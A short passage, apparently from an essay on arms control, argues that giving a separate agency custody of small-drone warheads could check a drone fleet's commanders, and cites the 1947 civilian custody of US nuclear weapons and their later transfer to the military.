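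Separate custody may be more useful for warheads than for counter-drone weapons. If a different agency held the warheads for small drones, the fleet's commanders would need its cooperation before they could attack anyone, and the agency wouldn't have to shoot down any drones to stop them. In 1947 the United States gave custody of its nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces argued that they needed the weapons closer to hand, and within about two decades presidents had transferred them all to the military. An agency holding drone warheads would face the same argument in every crisis.
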